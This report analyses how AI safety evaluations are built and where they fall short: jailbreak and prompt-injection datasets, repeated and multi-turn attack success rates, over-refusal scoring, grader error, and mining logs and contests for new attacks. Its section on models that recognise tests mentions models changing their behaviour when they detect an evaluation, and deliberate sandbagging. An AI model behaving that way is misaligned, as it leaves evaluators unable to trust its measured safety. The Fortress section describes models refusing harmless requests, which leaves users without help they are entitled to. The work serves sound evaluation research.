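This result supports their argument only if the reworded items are still requests for the same harm, and the evidence for that is indirect. GPT-4o wrote a description of each original item's harm. GPT-5.1 then graded the replies to the reworded items against that description, with instructions to rate a reply as safer if it no longer addressed the original harm. But GPT-5.1 had also reworded the items, so if it misinterpreted an item then, it might misinterpret the reply in the same way.

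On 100 replies that people checked, GPT-5.1's safety verdict matched the majority view of three experts 90% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed with each other 82% of the time on average. Much of GPT-5.1's agreement with the experts could be chance, because it rated 88% of the replies in the first round on AdvBench as unsafe. Golchin and Wetter give this imbalance as their reason for not reporting kappa. The check did not cover whether each reworded item asked for the same thing as the original.

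The errors would have to be very large to overturn the result. If half of the successes on reworded items were mistakes, the success rate would still be about 44%, more than ten times the rate for the originals. Replies to the reworded items also had to meet a stricter standard, because they counted as successes only if they were both unsafe and practical, while replies to the originals only had to be unsafe.

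The rewording changed more than the trigger words, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from removing them. Evaluators could directly check whether the reworded items request the same harm as the originals by showing people only the reworded items and asking what each one requests. If their answers matched the original requests, the claim that the harm stayed the same would be much stronger.

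Golchin and Wetter also infer that developers' private tests probably rely on similar words, because the developers had judged these models reasonably safe. This may be true, but a developer could also have more varied tests and release a model that fails some of them. Outsiders can't tell which is the case without seeing the private tests.

### Mixed labels in prompt injection collections

Labels can be a problem even when the prompts are varied. The security company HiddenLayer reviewed 12 public collections of prompt injections and judged whether each was suitable for testing filters. HiddenLayer develops such a filter and offers red-teaming services, and it describes its verdicts as professional opinion.

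| HiddenLayer's verdict | Collections | Items in total |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 4 | About 70,000 |
| Use with caution | 2 | About 328,000 |
| Not recommended | 6 | About 1.95 million |

About 83% of the items are in collections that HiddenLayer advises against, so an evaluator who chose by size would probably choose badly. The total also includes repeats, because one collection of 535,000 items repackages HackAPrompt, a set of 602,000 prompts from a hacking contest. Many of HackAPrompt's prompts try to make a model produce the same boastful phrase, so an evaluator learns little from them about attacks that aim to steal data.

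HiddenLayer's reviewers found that dataset creators often mix different problems under one label. Some items labelled as attacks ask for toxic or politically biased text without trying to override anyone's instructions. If a test set has 1,000 items labelled as prompt injections but 400 are just rude requests, a filter that catches every real injection and ignores rudeness would score 60%, and its developer might waste time fixing a fault that doesn't exist. The reviewers also found the opposite error in a collection of 535,000 items, where some prompts in the harmless half were not acceptable. A filter that correctly flagged those prompts would appear to raise false alarms.

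The reviewers' standards are not entirely consistent. They criticize HackAPrompt for having no labels, but two of the four collections they recommend have none either. They tested some of their opinions by sending prompts from four collections to three models, averaging about 250 prompts per measurement. The models refused HackAPrompt's prompts much less often than the malicious prompts in the recommended collections, which the reviewers took as a sign that HackAPrompt's attacks are weak. They acknowledge that a low refusal rate could also mean the attacks are very strong, because a model doesn't refuse when an attack succeeds, but the sample replies they read supported their view.

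HiddenLayer also warns that collections go out of date as developers train filters on the known attacks.

### What happens when datasets are merged

Merging many datasets might fill the gaps in each. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents JailbreakDB, which it describes as the largest public jailbreak dataset. JailbreakDB combines 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources with about 1.09 million harmless prompts from 14 sources.

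The jailbreak prompts are much less varied than the number of sources suggests. WildJailbreak and ReNeLLM supply 58% of them, and the four largest sources supply 81%. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about one prompt from AdvBench and one from HarmBench.

Merging also preserves the faults of the original datasets. JailbreakDB includes 515 of AdvBench's 520 items, so nearly all the near-duplicates Golchin and Wetter found must still be there. Its jailbreak label is also broad, covering both plain harmful requests and requests that use a technique to get around a model's safeguards, although a separate column lets evaluators tell them apart.

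A map of JailbreakDB would have the same problem with prompt length as Bennion and colleagues' map, but on a larger scale. Average prompt length ranges from 62 characters in one source to 6,085 in another, so the groups might largely separate short prompts from long ones.

Hong and colleagues advise anyone testing a defence to sample as evenly as possible across sources, report a result for each source, and weight the sources equally in the average. Equal weighting can change the result considerably. If a filter stopped 95% of the prompts from WildJailbreak and ReNeLLM but only 50% from each of the other 46 sources, it would stop about 76% of the whole collection, but its average across sources would be about 52%.

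Equal weighting also has drawbacks. The smallest source has only three prompts, so each would count as much as about 45,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, and one chance refusal would noticeably change the smallest source's result. Sources can also overlap in technique. GCG and its variant EnsembleGCG count as two sources, so this family of attacks would get double weight.

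## Experiments that change one feature of the test

Counts, audits and maps can show that a dataset has no Welsh questions or no long conversations, but they can't show whether this matters. If a model behaves just as well in Welsh, testers would have learned nothing new from the missing questions. To find out directly, testers can run an experiment in which they keep the harm the same, change one feature of the test and see whether the score changes. If it does, a dataset without that feature has a gap.

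For example, the library tester could ask her 100 questions in English and then in Welsh. Suppose the assistant gives away five endings in English and 20 in Welsh. Because she asked about the same novels both times, she can look only at those where the results differ. If the assistant gave away 18 endings only in Welsh and three only in English, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 0.15% of the time.

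According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic's guidance for testers similarly separates observational tests, which examine how a model behaves, from causal tests, which check whether a particular intervention changed that behaviour.

Changing only one feature of a test is difficult. When Golchin and Wetter removed trigger words from test prompts, they changed other wording too. Translating a question from English into Welsh can change its meaning, and a grader may read Welsh less well than English. Either problem could change the score even if the model handles the harm equally well in both languages.

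### Language

In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise: Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) changed the language of existing safety prompts. Singapore's AI safety institute led the work, with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages.

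The full English set had 699 prompts, including 251 jailbreaks and prompt injections. The rest covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and nonviolent crime, and 400 of them came from AILuminate. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the results. A third language model judged every reply, and people then reviewed its verdicts and overruled it where they disagreed.

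On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. The results don't show which model had which score. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English score.

The models did worse on jailbreaks than the averages suggest, and jailbreaks were the weakest category in every language where they were tested. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable replies to them only about half the time, which an evaluator using only English jailbreaks would have missed.

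Privacy showed the opposite pattern, with English scoring about eight points below the best other language for one model and about 14 below for the other. The smaller difference is weak evidence, because the best of several scores is likely to be partly due to luck, and a score of 80% on 148 prompts has a margin of error of about six points.

The harm didn't always stay the same either. One prompt was meant to test for a copyright violation involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese replies by the laws that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The copyright had expired there in 2016, so the request was harmless. The Cantonese set also had only 148 prompts and no jailbreaks, so its fairly good result isn't comparable with the others.

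Vij and colleagues found that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the replies rather than from annotators' subjectivity. This supports the main finding, although the team used only one run per language and few annotators. They also put the operator's instructions and the attack in the same message, which made it less clear which the model should obey. This may have lowered the jailbreak scores in every language, so the differences between languages are more informative than the scores.

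### Variety of attacks

A dataset can use too few attacks even if it tests the right harm in the right language. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI launched a leaderboard based on more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques, which its software combines into new attacks. It tested each of four models with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, using requests about weapons and cyberattacks in five risk domains. FAR.AI called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain.

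| Model | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Total universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Expert guidance raised the share of attacks that were universal jailbreaks from 6.3% with random attacks to 77% on Grok, and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini. A dataset of random combinations would have greatly understated what a skilled attacker could do to either model.

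The zeros need more care. If each random attack has a probability *p* of being a universal jailbreak, the chance of finding none in 1,000 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The largest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%*

Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of the upper limit. So the zeros are consistent with up to three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 random attacks, and an attacker who tried 10,000 might find about 30. If the true rate were 0.1%, about 37% of tests with 1,000 attacks would produce no universal jailbreaks.

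This limit applies only to attacks that FAR.AI's software might randomly assemble. It doesn't cover techniques missing from the software's list or the more complex dynamic attacks that FAR.AI left out of the first version of its standard. The 500 expert-guided attacks don't lower the limit in the same way, because experts don't choose attacks at random. A model could also have no universal jailbreaks and still be vulnerable, since an attack that worked on 70% of the requests in every domain would not count as universal.

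Large numbers of successful attacks can also be misleading. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers from three universities ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same small model. They then retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. PISmith found 7,132 and RL-Hammer found 4,282, so PISmith seemed to offer the better training data.

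The researchers then tried three new attacks on each retrained model, using 40 tasks. At worst, the model trained on PISmith's attacks failed on 19 tasks and the other failed on 11. That difference could be chance, but the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. They think this is partly because the tools kept reusing a few tricks in different words. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but these measured wording, and RL-Hammer satisfied its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

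Many of FAR.AI's 385 expert-guided jailbreaks for Grok could likewise be close variants of one another. An evaluator would need to group such attacks by technique before deciding how much they add to a dataset.

### Repeated attempts

Attackers can also try again. The security company Gray Swan publishes test results for many models on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website it launched on 1 December 2026. One of the site's 17 benchmarks tests agents with indirect prompt injection. According to iAfrica, a news site drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, attackers compromised the best performer, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and the worst, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% of the time.

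These figures count a case as compromised if any of the 15 attacks succeeds, so they aren't success rates for single attacks. If each attack has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate the success rate of a single attack.

| Model | Compromised within 15 attacks | Implied rate for one attack | Implied rate for 100 attacks |
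|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 0.16% | 14% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | 17% | Almost 100% |

The measured gap between the models depends on the number of attempts. Nemotron's rate is about 110 times Argon's with one attempt, but about 41 times with 15. With enough attempts, both rates would approach 100%.

The independence assumption is rarely accurate, because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), an article on a technology site, gives one model's results after one attempt and after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, or possibly an earlier version of that benchmark. The single-attempt rate was 0.2%, so the formula predicts about 3.0% after 15 attempts. The measured rate was 2.0%, and rounding can't explain the difference.

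Attackers who learn from failure can shift the result in the other direction. The researchers who compared PISmith and RL-Hammer also built a defence called PIPETTE. Help Net Security reports that ready-made attacks succeeded against it less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo, while attackers that kept rewriting their injections for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The tasks also differed, and the researchers had chosen those 40 because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the increase can't be attributed to persistence alone.

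Even figures on the same website may be based on different numbers of attempts. For chemical and biological misuse, Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the model. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% on the chemical test, while Argon's 2.3% is for a different harm and 15 attacks, so these figures don't show that Neon is less secure.

A model can also resist one type of attack and be fairly weak against another. GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests, but The Space Lab reports a rate of 20.0% for the model on the prompt injection benchmark after 15 attempts, ten times the rate for Claude Opus 5. An evaluator who had only one of these tests would get a very incomplete picture of the model.

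Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, although it also does private work for AI developers. Nvidia helped it develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, and an Nvidia model still came last on prompt injection. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but outsiders therefore can't check what the items cover.

### Longer conversations

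An attacker who gets a refusal can reply to it, which single-message datasets don't allow. The networking company Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single messages with longer conversations on 15 closed models. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these attack success rates:

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
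|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Moving from single messages to conversations changes the models' ranking as well as their rates. GPT-5.4 did better than Claude Opus 4.6 on single messages and worse in conversations. A company choosing between models on single-message scores could pick the one that does worse in conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the single-message and conversation rates differed by at least 15 percentage points for more than half of the models.

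Nova Micro's result shows that Cisco changed more than the length. If each conversation had started with one of the single messages and continued only after a refusal, adding messages could not have reduced the success rate. The conversations must have used different attacks, requests, or scoring. Each model also faced only about 97 conversations on average (1,456 ÷ 15), compared with about 2,000 single messages. At that sample size, a rate of 25% has a margin of error of about nine points, which is too small to explain GPT-5.4's increase but large enough to make the order of closely ranked models uncertain.

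In the study's clearest single change, the testers turned on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, and the success rate of attacks against the model in conversations fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security reports that the researchers found no public benchmark or model document that showed this kind of variation. An attack success rate published for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on could be far too low for someone who uses the model with reasoning off.

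According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends failing a model if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point in a simulated conversation. This makes sense because a correct refusal in the second message doesn't undo harmful instructions in the fifth. But longer conversations offer more chances to fail. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, a model would fail about 5% of five-reply conversations and 18% of twenty-reply ones. To find out whether gradual pressure makes a model more likely to reply inappropriately, testers would need to compare the failure rate per reply at different points in the conversation, or compare harmful conversations with neutral ones of the same length.

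In an example from the same guidance, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. No single message seems clearly harmful, but details that emerge over several messages suggest a romance scam. Anthropic has one model play the user and respond to what the tested model says. This is more realistic than a fixed script, but the conversation can develop differently each time, so testers need several runs to tell a real change from chance.

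### Scoring refusals and harmless requests

A test can also have a gap in its scoring, even if its prompts are good. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that someone built. It also questions equating safety with refusal, a habit noted by Chouldechova and colleagues.

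Anthropic's main example is suicide and self-harm. A model that refused every question on the subject would leave a person in crisis without help. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's view that "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". In biology and cybersecurity, the guidance recommends that models help with legitimate requests and withhold the operational details that would enable harm.

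Testers can detect excessive refusal by giving a model harmless requests on the same subjects as harmful ones. *Fortress*, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, pairs each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on a similar topic. For example, a request for a plan to repeat a crime might be paired with a question about the crime's history. The two requests differ mainly in purpose, so a model that reacts only to the topic will do badly on one of them.

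For each harmful request, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a reply gives information that someone could act on. Three language models answer each question, and the majority decides the answer. If a reply gets two yes answers out of five, its harm score is 40%. The tested model's risk score is its average harm score over all the harmful requests, and its over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless requests it refuses.

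| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with thinking | 18.06 | 5.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least risky of these four older models, but it also refused about one in five harmless requests. Claude 4 Sonnet scored better than Claude 3.5 Haiku on both risk and refusals of harmless requests, so lower risk doesn't always come with more refusals.

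The risk score is more detailed than pass or fail, but a score of 40 could mean that every reply was partly harmful or that 40% of replies were completely harmful and the rest were safe.

Anthropic also reports results for harmful and harmless requests separately in its self-harm tests. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of requests with clear risk and refused 0.075% of harmless ones. Anthropic puts ambiguous requests, such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress, in a third group, where testers may disagree more about the right response.

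### What models write when they don't refuse

The attack success rate measures how often a model fails, but two models with the same rate can produce very different harmful content. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this content in *HarmProfile*. They collected 80,539 harmful outputs from 23 models and sorted them into 15 categories and 57 subcategories.

They scored the outputs for harmfulness and variety. Half of the harmfulness score came from StrongREJECT's automatic grader, and the other half from how often GPT-4o-mini rated a model's output more harmful than another model's. They measured variety by comparing the outputs' wording, meaning and topics.

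The models had different weak points. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.87 out of 1 for harmfulness on requests for help with jailbreaks and 0.35 on copyright, while GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 on financial scams and 0.47 on dehumanising language. Their styles also differed. When producing harassment, DeepSeek tended to write step-by-step instructions, and Kimi invented realistic personal details. These differences could help an operator decide which filters to add, but a single success rate would not show them.

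These scores don't show how likely a model is to fail, because the dataset contains only harmful outputs. The two halves of the harmfulness score also had a correlation of only 0.41, so a model's rank may depend considerably on which half a reader relies on. Ma and colleagues see this as a reason to combine the halves, but averaging them doesn't show which is closer to real harm.

The paper also concludes that harmfulness and variety both grow with a model's general ability. The evidence for variety is reasonable (a correlation of 0.55, p = 0.018). For harmfulness, the correlation was 0.35 (p = 0.149). A correlation at least that strong would appear about 15% of the time if harmfulness and ability were unrelated. The study therefore suggests that more capable models write a wider range of harmful text, but it doesn't establish that harmfulness grows with ability.

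### Checking the grader

All of these experiments depend on graders, and a grader's mistakes can distort a comparison even when the overall failure rate looks accurate. Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. The grader catches 70 of the harmful replies, misses 30, and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 harmless ones. The measured failure rate is 11.5%, close to the true 10%, even though the grader made 75 mistakes.

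The developer then improves the model so that only 20 replies in 1,000 are harmful. The same grader catches 14 of them and wrongly flags 49 harmless ones, so the reported rate is 6.3%. The true rate of harmful replies has fallen by a factor of five, but the reported rate has fallen by less than half.

Testers can correct for this if they know how often the grader catches harmful replies and how often it flags harmless ones:

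*true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)*

Here, this gives (6.3% − 5%) ÷ (70% − 5%) = 2%. To estimate the catch and false alarm rates, testers need people to label a separate sample of replies for each version of the test, because a grader may be less accurate on one version than on another.

In the multilingual exercise, the judge model disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. These disagreements are about as large as the biggest differences between English and the other languages. Without human reviewers, Vij and colleagues could not have told whether the safeguards were weaker in a language or the judge was less accurate in it.

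The most common cause of disagreement was a reply that began with a warning but still gave harmful help. The judge often accepted the warning as sufficient. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also gave practical advice. The judge accepted the reply, but a person did not. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's guidance warns about the same mistake, and about judges that favour longer replies or models from their own company.

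Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers seeking grants, recommends comparing graders with experts and publishing the level of agreement. It also advises against letting a model grade itself or related models. FORTRESS only partly follows this advice, because o3 is one of its three judges and also appears in its ranking. The judges decide by majority, which limits o3's influence, but its vote still matters whenever the other two disagree.

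Human labels aren't perfect either. Vij and colleagues report that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. If people disagree with each other on 10% of replies, a judge that disagrees with them just as often may be no worse than another person.

Good grading can't make up for a small sample. Anthropic suggests at least 100 items for complex conversation tests and 1,000 for simpler single-message tests. At a failure rate of 5%, the margin of error is about four percentage points with 100 items and a little over one with 1,000. A 100-item conversation test could therefore detect a rise from 5% to 25%, but probably not from 5% to 8%. Even if a model passed all 100 items, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3%.

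### Models that recognise tests

These designs all assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. This may not hold for models that can tell they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. A model might also deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

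If a model recognises that it is being tested, its measured failure rates could all be too low, and they could also differ between two versions of a test. For example, a model might fail on 10% of harmful requests in real use, in both English and Welsh, but recognise 80% of the English test items as tests and only 40% of the Welsh ones. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, its measured failure rate would be 2% in English and 6% in Welsh. The tester would wrongly conclude that the model fails three times as often in Welsh, when the only difference is how often it recognised the test.

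The opposite error could occur if clumsy translations made the Welsh items easier to recognise as tests. The results might then fail to show a real weakness in Welsh. Longer conversations and unusual attacks could have similar effects, since either might make a test seem more or less like real use.

It is difficult to measure whether a model recognizes a test, because it may notice without saying so. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether models can distinguish tests from real deployment and whether they tend to do so. They tested four models in simulated work at an AI laboratory. They could read the full reasoning that the three Anthropic models wrote before answering, but not GPT-5's. Even full reasoning might not show whether a model recognized the test, because written reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer.

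Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Developers have responded by making tests more realistic. In January, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to a tool that automatically tests models in simulated situations, added features to do this. Kumari reports that Anthropic also bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and gives them realistic infrastructure.

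Testers could also vary realism by presenting the same harmful requests in an obviously artificial setting and in one based on real records, then comparing the failure rates. A higher rate in the realistic setting would suggest that the artificial test hides failures. If the rates were equal, the model might behave the same way everywhere, or it might have recognised both settings as tests. For this reason, Anthropic also plans to rely on evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models after deployment.

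## Records of real use and public attack contests

Audits and experiments can only test features that an evaluator has already thought of. Conversation logs and public contests can reveal cases that no evaluator has listed, because they contain requests and attacks that other people wrote. The logs record people using a chatbot for their own purposes, and the contests pay people to get past its safeguards.

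### From a conversation log to a test item

Suppose the library has a million stored conversations with its assistant and can't pay anyone to read them all. Its staff run software on a sample to flag conversations that look harmful. They group the flagged conversations by similarity and read a few from each group. In one group, people are asking where other borrowers live. The staff compare this group with their test questions, find none about borrowers' addresses, and write some.

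Sampling can easily miss rare harms. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no examples. Flagging conversations with software makes larger samples practical, but it finds only harms the software can detect.

People still need to read the flagged conversations because many flags are wrong. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) wanted a set of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They sent each prompt to a small model, used a filter to flag toxic replies, and read all 1,200 prompts whose replies it flagged. Only 54 were jailbreaks, so counting every flag as a jailbreak would have overstated the number by a factor of 22.

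### Tactics found in public logs

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), an early large study of this kind, used flagged single-turn conversations from WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. To remove plain harmful requests, the researchers kept only the prompts that got a harmful reply from a model with light safety training, about 16,850 in all. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched all the prompts for these tactics and any new ones. It found 105,438 examples, and software grouped those with similar definitions into 5,688 clusters.

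The researchers ran the same analysis on 500 prompts from each of three public datasets for safety training, and found 66 to 84 clusters in each. These counts exaggerate the gap, because the logs supplied more than 30 times as many prompts. A fairer comparison is the average number of tactics per prompt, which was 6.3 in the logs and about two in the training datasets. But the filter had already removed the plainest requests from the logs, which would raise their average. A collection of 666 jailbreak templates averaged 6.6 tactics per prompt, so the shortage was in the training data rather than in every public dataset.

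The 5,688 clusters are also not 5,688 separate techniques. Iyer and colleagues sorted the attacks from hundreds of papers into 507 types. The counts probably differ more because one team divided attacks more finely than because chatbot users are inventive.

The study's researchers combined the tactics they found to write WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 synthetic prompts and responses that later became one of the two largest sources in JailbreakDB. Because the datasets evaluators use now include the study's results, an evaluator looking for gaps today would need newer logs.

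In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) collected 2.2 million conversations from six public sources, including two hacking events. They compared about 104,000 of these conversations on measures such as length, vocabulary and predictability, and found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations. They conclude that the sophistication of people's attacks has a practical limit.

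That conclusion depends on an unusual definition of a jailbreak. Creo and colleagues used toxicity scores to label conversations. They counted a failed jailbreak if only the user's messages were toxic, and a successful one if the model's replies were toxic too. This method could count a user who swore about a late parcel as a failed attacker, and would probably miss one who politely obtained a fraudulent letter. The study is better evidence about openly toxic conversations than about skilled attacks, which often avoid toxic wording.

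Definitions also affect how common jailbreaks seem. Jailbreaks make up about 5% of conversations by Creo and colleagues' definition. Yu and colleagues cite about 1% for WildChat, based on well-known jailbreak patterns. Piet and colleagues confirmed 54 cases, about 0.3% of the WildChat prompts they used, but they read only the prompts that had produced a toxic reply.

### How detectors age

Attacks can change without becoming more complex. Piet and colleagues studied this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. An evaluator who kept testing the detector on jailbreaks from the first month would still have reported a miss rate of about 0.2%.

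The exact increase is uncertain because about 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated. Piet and colleagues took 76 jailbreaks from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on which ones worked. For each day, they drew ten at random, favouring those with many votes or a recent rise in votes. These draws are a reasonable guess at what people were using, but not a record of use. The other 900 or so jailbreaks came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked them by hand.

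Most of the jailbreaks were templates without a harmful request, so the team added requests from existing datasets, including BeaverTails. The study therefore shows how techniques changed in 2023 but can't reveal new harms. It also covers only single-message jailbreaks that people wrote to work with many different requests, and assumes attackers don't try to evade the detector.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week, using its own verdicts as labels. When set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged one. Retraining on human labels did no better. But the detector needed enough human labels to start with. With only one week of them and monthly retraining, it caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, almost the same as without retraining (95.5%).

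Retraining the detector on its own verdicts also did little to prepare it for unfamiliar attacks. The team tested it on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attack methods that were not in the data. The retrained detector caught 14% of the GCG attacks that produced harmful replies and 10% of the AutoDAN attacks that did.

A second system, which the team calls active monitoring, caught 79% and 51%. When a prompt gets a harmful reply, the system replaces the request inside it with ten other harmful requests and checks how many kinds of harm the model then produces. Because it tests what a prompt does rather than how it is worded, it is more useful for finding attacks that a dataset lacks. But it wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, or 10,000 per million, so people would have to review what it finds.

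### Logs that only developers can read

Public logs are a small, ageing sample of real use. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations, so the most informative evidence is often available only to the company that built the model.

Anthropic searches its own logs with a system called Clio. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, describes how Clio works. One language model notes the main features of each conversation and leaves out personal details. The system groups similar conversations, a model summarises each group, and another model checks the summaries for any remaining personal details.

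Grouping conversations can reveal misuse that no single conversation shows. *Clio* (2024) reports finding attempts to generate spam automatically across multiple accounts. Each request might have looked like ordinary advertising copy, so a dataset that tests one conversation at a time would miss the pattern. Anthropic also uses Clio to watch for unexpected problems when it releases new capabilities and before major elections.

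Clio protects privacy by removing small groups of conversations, which makes rare harms harder to find. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. With that minimum, a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a million and be removed from the results. Anthropic would need to analyse about five million conversations to expect 50 examples.

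OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes how researchers use logs to look for failures before releasing a model. They take recent conversations, delete the old model's reply and have the new model write another. Because the new model is answering real messages, it has fewer clues that it is being tested. The researchers search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of failure and estimate how often each kind will occur. After release, they repeat the measurements on real conversations to check the estimates.

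*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports on about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at real usage data, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. When the rate of a failure type changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. This is good evidence that the method detects large changes, although a forecast can get the direction right and still be far off on the rate.

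The simulation can also miss rare failures. If its 1.3 million conversations were divided evenly, each model would have 325,000. A sample of that size has a 72% chance of containing no instance of a harm that occurs in one conversation per million.

Much of the riskiest use is outside the sample too. The study includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and traffic from other companies' software. An attached file could contain an indirect prompt injection, and a coding agent can do damage that a chatbot can't. People planning harmful requests also have a reason to use temporary chats. The researchers say their estimates best represent the conversations left after these exclusions.

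Replaying old conversations also can't show what users would have asked if the new model had answered differently earlier, because they were responding to the old model. If a new model is better at planning, for example, people may start giving it tasks that nobody gave the old one.

### Contests with prizes

Contests give outside evaluators new attacks to study without needing access to private logs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one of the largest, which Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. In one job, a medical assistant had to keep other patients' records private. Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded, and every model broke its rules repeatedly.

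Dividing these totals gives a success rate of about 3.4%, but the paper reports an overall average of 12.7% because it counts successes per user session, and a session can contain several attempts. By this measure, indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. Contestants chose their own methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a dataset with only direct attacks would miss a serious weakness in agents.

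Automated graders judged the attacks first, and experts from government institutes could review appeals. This may have inflated the count of successes, because contestants had a reason to appeal attacks wrongly judged as failures but not those wrongly judged as successes.

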